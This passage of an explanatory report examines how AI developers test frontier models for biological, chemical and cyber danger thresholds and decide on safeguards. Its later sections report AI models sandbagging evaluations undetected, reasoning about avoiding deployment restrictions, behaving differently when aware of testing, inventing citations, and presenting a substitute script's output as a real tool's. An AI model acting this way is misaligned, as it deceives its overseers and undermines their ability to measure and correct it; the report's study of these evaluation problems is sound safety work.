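The other biological and chemical tests involved people, and most informed both thresholds. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get as much dangerous help as they can from a model that does not refuse requests, and they rate the help on a common scale. Chemists rated Mythos 5's help at or near the level of a specialist, and two biologists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist or better. A panel from the consultancy Deloitte found it more capable overall than Mythos Preview. The experts also reported overoptimistic plans, estimates of the same quantity that varied between sessions, and few original ideas. This method takes specialists' time and produces judgements instead of measurements,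 but a specialist can notice a fatal error that no marking scheme covers.

An uplift trial adds a comparison between people who have the model and people who don't. In one, seven chemists with PhDs worked with the model, while three others had only the internet. Anthropic reports a significant advantage for the group with the model, but a comparison group of three is too small to show how large the advantage was. The biological trial had five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but reviewers who tested the plans found critical gaps in every one.

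Anthropic's strongest single piece of evidence towards CB-2 came from an exercise in designing a defence against a hypothetical engineered disease of rice. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours and access to Mythos 5. Three of the biologists were plant-disease specialists, including two world-leading experts, and the other three were general microbiologists. Independent graders judged two of the three generalist pairs better than all three specialist pairs, on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that work of this kind would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI.

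Anthropic concluded that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The result fits that conclusion, since generalists would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five if the two groups had been equally good. But no team worked without the model, so the exercise does not show how big the specialists' advantage would have been without it. The six results took 192 hours of skilled work, not counting grading.

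### Exploits

Cyber tests are easier to mark because a program can check whether an exploit works. Anthropic sorts cyber abilities into two tiers in its Frontier Compliance Framework, a document separate from the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful technical help with known attack methods, but large operations still need human input. A Tier 2 model can run whole operations by itself and develop new methods. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in Tier 1 but added safeguards to the public version because of how well the model did on the tests.

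Four of those tests differ in how much they hand to the model:

- CyberGym supplies a description of a known flaw in open-source software, and the model has to reproduce it. There are 1,507 such tasks.
- ExploitBench supplies a version of V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, with a known flaw, and the patch that fixes it. The model has to build an exploit. There are 41 flaws, and a program checks for 16 signs of progress, from a first crash to running any code the attacker likes.
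- The Firefox 147 test supplies 50 kinds of crash in the browser's JavaScript engine, without the browser's outer defences. The model has to choose a usable one and turn it into a full exploit.
- Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test supplies only a starting point in fully patched software. The model has to find a flaw and begin to exploit it, at about 830 starting points in 228 projects.

The measured gap between two models depends heavily on which test the developer picks. On CyberGym, Mythos 5 reproduced 83.8% of the flaws and Opus 4.8 reproduced 78.1%. On the Firefox test, Mythos 5 produced a full exploit in 88.4% of 250 attempts, against 8.8% for Opus 4.8, though Opus 4.8 often gained partial control of the program. If Anthropic had used only CyberGym, it would have seen little difference between Opus 4.8, which it sells to everyone, and Mythos 5, which it restricts to vetted partners.

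Scores for the same model on the same test can differ too. Anthropic measured GPT-5.5 at 4.44 out of 16 on ExploitBench. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits* reports that the test's makers measured it at 5.51. Anthropic warns that its figures may not be comparable with public ones because it ran every model with safeguards off and in the same standard software. Elicitation made a smaller difference for Mythos 5, whose average rose from 10.44 to 10.75 when the software prompted it to keep trying after it stopped early. David Brumley, one of the test's makers, cautions that Chrome is an unusually sophisticated target and that the results may not hold for something like a web application.

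Benchmarks of this kind do not stay useful for long. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that OpenAI's scores on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles with a hidden answer, rose from 27% to 76% between August and November 2025. Anthropic has stopped running an older benchmark, Cybench, because recent models solve nearly all of it. ExploitBench appeared in May 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it that September, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

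ExploitGym, which also tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits, still leaves room for higher scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on it. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* reports that GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released to vetted customers in November, scored 48.5%.

Real software is still a useful test because no model has found all of its flaws. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI announced when it released the model that its researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla classed as high severity. The model had also helped to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. These results are close to what OpenAI's Critical threshold describes, but the threshold requires a model to work without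 human intervention, and the totals do not show how much the researchers contributed.

### Simulated network attacks

An exploit is one step in an attack. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests whether a model can link many steps in a simulated computer network called a cyber range. One range, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a company network that would take human experts about 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. "Doing Life" is similar but adds basic defences such as antivirus software on every machine, and "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system. In all three, the institute planted weaknesses for the model to find, and nobody responded when the model set off an alarm.

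The AI Security Institute's newest cyber range, Zero Energy, has no planted attack route. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 2026) describes it as an enterprise network whose design had gone through a security review. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. They had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts.

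The range took five months to build, and a typical successful run took about 15 hours and cost $168, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. At that price, all 12 runs would cost about $2,000. Building a network that the next model won't solve immediately accounts for nearly all the expense of such a test.

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended, though no login credentials. The result is therefore good evidence that the models can take over a well-built network from inside, but much weaker evidence that they can break into one. The institute still regards the score as a minimum, because the models behaved in new ways that suggested further ability.

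| Test | What the score counts | Results without cyber safeguards | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Known flaws reproduced at the first try | Mythos 5: 83.8%; Mythos Preview: 83.1%; Opus 4.8: 78.1% | Anthropic |
| OSS-Fuzz | Starting points where the model could at least write to memory it should not reach | Mythos 5: 32.4%; Mythos Preview: 31.1%; Opus 4.8: 18.2% | Anthropic |
| Firefox 147 | Full working exploits | Mythos 5: 88.4%; Mythos Preview: 70.8%; Opus 4.8: 8.8% | Anthropic |
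| ExploitBench | Share of the 16 signs of progress | Mythos 5: 78%; Mythos Preview: 69%; Opus 4.8: 40%; GPT-5.5: 34% | Anthropic |
| The Last Ones | Complete attacks | Mythos 5: 6 of 10; Mythos Preview: 6 of 10 | Anthropic |
| Cooling Tower | Complete attacks | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10; Mythos 5: none | Anthropic |
| Doing Life | Complete attacks | No model by June 2026; best attempt 21 of 23 steps | Anthropic |
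| Zero Energy | Complete attacks | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 finished runs; GPT-5.6 Sol: none | Mathur |

### OpenAI's set of tests

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) groups the tests by the threshold they inform. Biology has one set for High capability and another for Critical, cybersecurity has one for Critical, and AI self-improvement has one for High. Each area also has assessments that OpenAI labels informational. Anthropic similarly assigns each of its biological tests to known weapons, novel weapons or both.

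The two companies differ more over AI research. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's commentary on the system card, reports that OpenAI uses five tests for its High threshold in self-improvement. In the first stage, the model has to find out why a past OpenAI experiment failed and write a small program that runs faster than an existing one on an OpenAI chip. In the second, it has to speed up the training of a small language model, improve an already trained one on a fixed budget, and compete on machine-learning problems. OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the threshold but GPT-6.2 Sol had not.

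Anthropic relies more on watching its staff use the model. For Opus 4.5, it asked 18 of its heaviest users whether the model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher, and none thought it could. For Mythos 5, it drew on extensive internal use before release. A survey takes little effort and covers work that short tests can't imitate, but the respondents are the company's own staff.

Outside testers can help with that, and their results also show how much a finding depends on the test. On OpenAI's own biological tests, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra at the High level and slightly better at the Critical level. In outside tests, Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found gains in some areas and losses in others. In cybersecurity, the AI Security Institute placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the frontier, but Irregular, another outside tester, found no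 improvement over GPT-6 Astra.

thezvi suspects that the model recognised the biological tests and held back. That is possible, given what OpenAI found about sandbagging in GPT-6 Astra, but the scores alone cannot establish it. Mythos 5 also lost marks on a virology task, and there the explanation was that it had written shorter answers.

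## How well do the tests predict what a malicious user could do?

A capability score measures what a model does for a skilled tester, but capability thresholds concern what a malicious user could do with it, which also depends on the user's judgement, patience and laboratory skills. In biology, the usual worry is a malicious beginner, and a few researchers have directly measured how much a model helps beginners.

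### A trial in a working laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone got four hours of training in using language models, then eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in the summer of 2025.

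The tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus from gene therapy. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA, and then producing the virus in the cells. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which participants had used an AI model.

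Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The team had expected 40.4% to succeed with models and 18.8% without. A panel of subject experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, had forecast 27% and 12%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with models divided by the rate without runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the main result alone is compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

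The separate tasks were more informative. In cell culture, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, which is a statistically significant difference. People with models also got further before they stopped, and they were ahead at all of the 22 steps the team monitored except finishing the DNA task.

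After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model that pooled all five tasks in the trial, so that the easy tasks, where success was more common, could inform the estimate for the hard ones. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect and even a lower chance of success, but they put the probability of at least some benefit at about 85%. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, also describes a positive but not statistically significant trend in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

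The models of mid-2025 probably helped beginners modestly, but did not turn them into competent virologists in eight weeks. An average effect much above 2.6-fold per task is hard to reconcile with the data.

### Wrong advice as well as clumsy hands

A November 2026 reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND makes it harder to argue, as some people do, that the trial proves that laboratory skill is the real barrier and that no chatbot can supply it.

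Before starting the hands-on part of the DNA task, participants had to choose the right fragments from a bank of 17 and a suitable method of joining them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right materials. But in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found from the participants' notebooks that many had requested the right fragments along with others. In their last attempt, only 29 people used fragments and a method that could have worked. The original count had made the laboratory work seem to be the obstacle, because only 12 of the 56 finished.

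The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore be as high as 12 in 29, or 41%, instead of 12 in 56, or 21%. If all 60 people who requested any materials had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 would have finished, twice as many as did. This is a high estimate, since the people who found the right plan may also have been better in the laboratory.

Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope much better with badly written prompts. The trial can't show whether the models of late 2026 are dangerous. One known cause of its weak result has at least partly gone, but 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed, and better advice on a computer does not show how many beginners would now succeed in the lab. Finding that out would require repeating the trial with current models.

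Even a clear measurement of uplift would not establish how much the risk of an attack increases. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a future repeat found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. The smaller increase in risk fits the fact that an attacker also needs a motive, materials and a way to avoid being caught.

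### Larger effects on a computer

Novices gain much more from AI models when the task is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people hard biology problems and either internet search alone or internet search plus a choice of models. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, did longer design and coding tasks, typically one each. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

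Overall accuracy rose about 3.4-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as "4.16× more accurate", but that figure is a ratio of odds.

| Study | Task | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Core sequence for producing a virus, in a laboratory | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Hong and colleagues | Cell culture, in a laboratory | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Virology Capabilities Test, troubleshooting questions | 5.1% | 27.7% |
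| Zhang and colleagues | Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, written questions | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Long-form virology design, with the key paper supplied | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Both studies used models of the same generation, so most of the difference probably comes from the tasks. In the test in the last row, participants received the scientific paper they needed, and the advantage of having a model disappeared. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these participants only had to read the paper instead of searching for the information, which suggests that the models had been helping with the search. This result is less certain because the participants' instructions left something out.

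Cybersecurity has far less evidence of this kind. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) proposes a controlled study in which developers repair vulnerabilities with or without a model, but the study concerns defence and has no results yet. Trials with people also matter less in cybersecurity because testers can let a model carry out the attack itself, which they can't do in biology. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* quotes Steph Guerra of RAND as saying that nobody can test someone actually building a bioweapon.

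In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's models also used, outside a test, the abilities the test was meant to measure. But most simulated networks lack defenders who respond to alarms, so cyber scores can also overstate what a malicious user could do.

### Why scores may exaggerate the danger

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Participants in the Hong trial could use o3, but it did not bring them to a virologist's level. One likely reason is that experts write the test questions in precise technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. Joe Torres, a co-author of the trial, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models often gave quick, plausible answers that were wrong. Both groups in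 the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching.

SecureBio disputes how much protection this offers. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak divide laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. They estimate that hand techniques such as pipetting take days to learn with supervision and weeks without, while learning to diagnose failures that no manual covers takes years. They think the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. The trial gives them some support, since more than half of the participants who had only the internet succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be hard. But only about 6% of all participants completed the core sequence in eight weeks, so the basic skills are easier to learn one at a time than to combine.

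Tests also leave out some of the difficulties a malicious user would face. Even in the Hong trial, participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the researchers simplified the DNA work. Anthropic says AI tends to do worse in real-world work than on well-specified tasks, an effect it knows best from software engineering, so it gives less weight to impressive scores on its own tests. That is reasonable, but Anthropic doesn't say how large the adjustment should be, and a developer that wants to release a model has an incentive to make it large.

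Asking people how much a model helped them does not reliably solve the problem. Over the eight weeks of the Hong trial, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while people without models grew more convinced that models would have helped. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, people with models were more confident and more accurate, but still overconfident. Anthropic's biological uplift trial relied partly on the teams' own reports, so its finding of moderate to high uplift deserves some caution.

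### Why scores may miss some of it

Many participants in these studies got less help from the models than the models could provide. On one molecular biology test in the Zhang study, the best model working alone scored 49%, while novices using models scored 25%. In the Hong trial, 40% of the participants with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask about sick-looking cells. Participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture.

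The user's skill seems to matter more. In Anthropic's chemical tests of Mythos 5, the model gave more help to users with more scientific expertise, so a trial with beginners may understate what a trained attacker could achieve. Anthropic uses the same observation to argue that tests may overstate what ordinary users could do, since a model's performance drops quickly when the person steering it lacks expertise. Both can be true, and which one matters depends on how skilled the attacker in the threat model is.

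A model can score below its ability because testers elicited it poorly or because it held back. Anthropic looked for signs of holding back in 2,440 Mythos 5 transcripts, most of them from its tests on known biological weapons. Mythos Preview graded each transcript for signs such as refusals or deliberate errors, and a researcher read the nine that scored above a low cut-off. In six, the helpful-only version considered refusing a task and then did it. In two, it wrote that it would not try too hard to get DNA past DNA suppliers' screening. In the ninth, the model declined to cheat on a programming task.

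Both cases of holding back come from the test on which Mythos 5 missed Anthropic's low-concern mark. Anthropic replies that evading the screening makes the fragments harder to assemble correctly, so models make similar compromises just to complete the task. It found no case of materially worse work. It also argues that expert testers would have noticed and overcome any hesitation, and that several of its most important results came from harmless tasks.

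The results on harmless tasks are the strongest evidence that the model didn't underperform on purpose, because a model has little reason to do so in an exercise about protecting rice. The transcript review is weaker evidence because it depends on what the model wrote down, and another Anthropic model did the first reading. A model that underperformed on purpose without writing about it could pass the review, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform on purpose without being caught.

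Test awareness also makes scores harder to interpret, because it can raise them as well as lower them. In one transcript, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 concluded from the format of the DNA task that it was probably in a test, and took this as a reason to help. Anthropic measured this awareness with two methods that read the model's internal activity, and by asking the model afterwards how realistic the situation had seemed. The three measures agreed only weakly.

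When Anthropic suppressed one internal signal linked to Mythos 5's awareness of being tested, the model misbehaved more in tests of its conduct, though it still rarely helped with weapons. The experiment did not measure ability, so it does not show how much this awareness distorts the biology scores.

Finally, a model can become more useful after release without any change to the model. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, found that AI agents can take the first steps in operating specialised biological software, which could reduce the expertise a user needs. Anthropic's testers reported that Mythos 5 invented citations and data and tended to lose track of constraints in long sessions. Anthropic expects that better prompts and surrounding software could fix both problems, so an attacker using the model a year after release might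 not face them.

### When every model passes

A test is saturated when models pass it so easily that it no longer separates one level of danger from the next. One example is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions. The only mark Anthropic set for it is the experts' average of 22%, and by May 2026 the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times. Models could still score higher, but nobody has established which score means a model can coach a beginner all the way to a working virus or replace a scarce specialist.

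The Hong trial shows that the experts' average was not the score at which models start to give beginners substantial help, because models that beat most virologists on the test gave beginners little measurable help with the core sequence. Since models already score above that average, exceeding it will not distinguish a more dangerous model when one arrives. A very low score would still be reassuring, but frontier models no longer get very low scores.

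Evaluators can respond by building harder tests or by scoring the existing ones more finely. In its RNA design task, Anthropic found that two new measures distinguished its recent models better than the original measures did: how well a model predicts the top 5% of sequences, and the median quality of its designs. Anthropic set no threshold for danger on either measure, so they can show that one model is better than another, but not that it has become dangerous.

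Laboratory trials with beginners are far from saturated, because only about 6% of participants complete the tasks. Their weakness is that they are slow. The eight-week Hong trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared the following February. OpenAI and Anthropic had each released a newer model before the trial ended.

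## How is the decision made when the tests are inconclusive?

The trials with beginners leave it unclear whether a model helps a good deal, a little or not at all, and a developer with results like these still has to decide what to release. It can add safeguards only once it has shown that the model reaches the threshold, or, like the fictional company Tern, it can add them unless it has shown that the model falls short. When the results are inconclusive, the first rule leads to no extra safeguards and the second to the full set.

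Companies clear some models even though no test excludes every possibility. If they required certainty, they would have to apply safeguards to every model they made. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) rules out High capability in AI self-improvement for that model, which did about as well as its predecessor, or slightly worse, on OpenAI's own engineering and research problems.

The burden of proof also affects how a company scores a test. Refusing a biology question doesn't show that a model can't answer it, so OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. A model that answers 50% of the questions correctly and refuses another 30% would score 80%.

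### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Claude Opus 4 was the first model that Anthropic released under its ASL-3 protections, which the company decided to use before it had the model's test results. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold not to need them, but it had improved on test tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives two reasons for protecting the next model whatever the results. The company wanted the protections working before they were required, and it expected to need practice in refining them.

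Opus 4 then did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the tests, including tasks about acquiring a virus. Several outside red-teamers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. None of this established that the model had reached the threshold, and Anthropic didn't claim that it had.

One team at Anthropic reported on Opus 4's abilities, another criticised the report, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive made the decision. They placed Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a "precautionary, provisional action", which they could withdraw if further tests showed that the model did not need those protections. They ruled out the need for the stricter ASL-4 protections. They kept the less capable Sonnet 4, released at the same time, at ASL-2.

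Anthropic observed that determining whether a model has crossed a threshold takes longer the closer the model is to it. This is a good argument against waiting for proof, because the wait would be longest for the models most likely to be dangerous.

### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

ChatGPT agent could search the web, run code and work through long tasks by itself. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the company treated the agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Under OpenAI's framework, the company's leadership was responsible for this decision, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group.

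The evidence on the agent was mixed. A helpful-only version with web access did no better than earlier models on virology troubleshooting, and it scored below the median expert at finding errors in published laboratory protocols. SecureBio gave the agent ten very hard questions that required a thorough literature search, and the agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. But when the agent couldn't install a biological design tool, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's.

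Seven specialists in biosafety and biosecurity also spent three to five hours each with the helpful-only version. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience, but they found errors that could set back even a semi-experienced person by months and cost thousands of dollars. OpenAI's threshold concerns novices, so these results supported placing the model below the threshold about as much as above it.

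OpenAI based its decision on the trend. Its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and it argued that several improvements that each look minor can together put a model over it. For example, suppose the threshold is 100 and four successive models have true abilities of 92, 95, 98 and 101, measured with an error of 5 points either way. Each 3-point gain is smaller than the error, so a company that waited for a clear jump between releases would miss that the fourth model had crossed the threshold.

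A month later, OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry, again as a precaution and without definitive evidence.

### GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026

OpenAI had more definite criteria in cybersecurity. It uses canary thresholds, test scores meant to warn that a model may have a dangerous ability. OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. It then linked each skill to a test. In November 2025, OpenAI rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High, though it expected a model to cross the High threshold soon. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests.

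GPT-5.3-Codex improved most in simulated attacks on networks, where it solved 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. A scenario counted as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of 16 attempts. The two models did equally well on hacking puzzles. On the test of consistency, which involved breaking into web applications, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex 87%.

OpenAI considers passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for High capability, partly because the simulated networks had less protection and less clutter than real ones. Failing a test can rule out High capability, but only if the model was trying to pass. The evaluator Apollo Research found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes underperformed on questions about biology or chemistry, and that in some cases it reasoned explicitly about avoiding restrictions on its deployment.

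There was also evidence that the model was below the threshold. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that the model completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, a test of multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints. Irregular describes the High rating as a precaution that canary thresholds can trigger, which is consistent with OpenAI's account.

OpenAI said it was treating the model as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level, but chief executive Sam Altman called it "our first model that hits 'high'" in a post, as Fortune (2026) reported. Someone who read only his post would think OpenAI had found that the model reached High.

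The Safety Advisory Group judged that the safeguards reduced the risk enough. Most of the safeguards did not affect ordinary users. Any logged-in user could use the model's advanced cyber abilities by default, and OpenAI asked for proof of identity only from people who often used them for high-risk work.

### GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026

OpenAI went from taking precautions with Astra to making a finding about it in less than four weeks. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability in cybersecurity. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* pointed out that the announcement was a preliminary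 assessment, not a classification.

Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, but it might have seen some of the flaws during training. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in the same browser engine. Astra did much better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

In expert-led assessments, Astra attacked a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an exploit that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. On the operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

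That conclusion still took some judgement. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems and to work without human intervention, while the published examples concern one browser and one operating system, and experts led the tests. But finding an unknown flaw and exploiting it is the ability the threshold describes. Biology has no equivalent test. That is probably why OpenAI could settle the question for Astra within weeks, but in February 2026, seven months after ChatGPT agent, was still only treating its models as High in biology.

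OpenAI had already done much of the work on the required safeguards when it made the finding. It judged them good enough for release the same day, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the launch two days later. If the company had started on the safeguards only after the finding, it would have had to delay the release or launch without them.

Google's safety assessment that autumn also could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon had reached various capability thresholds, according to thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

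### Mythos 5 and novel weapons

In June 2026, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known weapons, as it had done with many earlier models. It concluded that the model fell short of CB-2, the threshold for replacing the scarce experts needed for novel weapons. Anthropic called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models" and said Mythos 5 was close to the threshold. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision on such questions.

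Anthropic cited three main pieces of evidence that the model might be over the threshold. The generalists succeeded in the rice-disease exercise, the model's accuracy held steady on misleading data in the gene-therapy task, and several expert red-teamers independently reported that the model did work they would otherwise have sought from a specialist consultant.

Of the model's weaknesses, Anthropic gave the most weight to two. First, the model reliably combined and extended published knowledge but rarely produced anything reviewers considered new. When it did go beyond the literature, people needed their own expertise to tell promising ideas from speculation. Second, its strategic judgement was poor. It carried out plans even after detecting flaws in them, and it overlooked how errors build up over a long project.

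These weaknesses matter because a world-leading specialist is valuable to a weapons team largely for having new ideas and noticing when a plan will fail. But the team in Anthropic's threat model already has several recent PhDs, who could supply some of the judgement the model lacks. Anthropic itself expects Mythos 5 to speed up such a team's work and materially increase its chances of success. Among the limitations that count against CB-2, Anthropic also lists that it could not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory. But untested designs might work or fail, so the lack of testing is a reason for uncertainty rather than evidence against CB-2.

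Anthropic therefore set a different burden of proof for each threshold. It would have needed compelling evidence to conclude that Mythos 5 was below CB-1. For CB-2, it weighed the evidence and decided that the model was probably below the threshold, although it thought the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. If it had applied the CB-1 approach to CB-2, it would almost certainly have had to treat Mythos 5 as over the threshold.

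Anthropic added safeguards anyway. Fable 5, the public version of the model, got new classifiers that restrict frontier research in biology and pass blocked requests to an Opus model. Anthropic also began a trusted-access programme for vetted researchers. It judged the remaining risk from novel weapons to be low, but higher than for any previous model. It also thought a determined and well-resourced state would have a significant chance of gaining access to the unprotected abilities, for example by stealing the weights.

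A different verdict on the threshold might have changed little for Fable 5's users. Under the policy Anthropic published a month later, a model that reaches CB-2 needs protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider set of uses, and Fable 5 already had something close to that. Anthropic has also acknowledged that once it has safeguards in place, whether a model has crossed a threshold is "less load-bearing".

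The threshold influenced the testing, since Anthropic used the gene-therapy and RNA tasks to look for CB-2 abilities. Because the verdict was close, Anthropic also published its evidence on both sides. But the threshold didn't require Anthropic to add the new classifiers. Anthropic chose to add them, so it could also narrow or remove them without breaking a rule about CB-2. A binding rule matters most when a company is under commercial pressure and would rather not follow it, and here the protection depended on Anthropic's goodwill. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company has since revised the threshold.

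OpenAI has started to test the kind of originality that Mythos 5 seemed to lack. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one of the new tests, in which the model has to develop a new method for a prediction task in computational biology. OpenAI grades the method's novelty separately from its accuracy, and calls the test exploratory. A test like this could make a verdict on novel weapons depend less on reviewers' impressions.

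### When is precaution worth its cost?

A calculation with invented numbers helps explain why developers add some safeguards on weak evidence and hold others back. Let p be the chance that a model is over the threshold. Suppose that releasing it without safeguards causes an expected harm of 1,000 units if it is over the threshold and none if it is not. A safeguard that removes 80% of the harm then prevents 800 × p units on average, and it is worth adding when that amount is greater than its drawbacks, measured in the same units.

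A narrow classifier might cause losses of 20 units, while a broad restriction might cause losses of 200, mostly in lost research. This example assumes for simplicity that both remove 80% of the harm, or 800 units. The classifier is then worth using when p is above 20 ÷ 800, or 2.5%, while the restriction is worth using only when p is above 200 ÷ 800, or 25%.

| Chance that the model is over the threshold | Expected harm prevented | Net benefit of the narrow classifier (cost 20) | Net benefit of the broad restriction (cost 200) |
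|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16 | −4 | −184 |
| 10% | 80 | +60 | −120 |
| 40% | 320 | +300 | +120 |

If there is a 10% chance that a model is harmful, a developer should switch on the classifier but hold off on the restriction. OpenAI did roughly this with GPT-5.3-Codex, acting without proof but letting most users keep their access. The more disruptive measures for Astra, such as pausing internal work and limiting advanced security work to a small group, came when the evidence was stronger.

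The calculation also shows how much a better test is worth. Suppose p is 20% and a perfect test is available. Without the test, the developer would use the classifier, so the test can only save the classifier's cost of 20 units, and only in the 80% of cases where the model is harmless. The test is therefore worth 16 units. If the restriction were the only safeguard available, the developer would do nothing without the test, because an expected saving of 160 units doesn't justify a cost of 200. The test would let the developer apply the restriction in the 20% of cases where the model is dangerous, gaining 600 units each time, so it is worth 120 units. This may be why Anthropic analysed CB-2 in so much more detail than CB-1.

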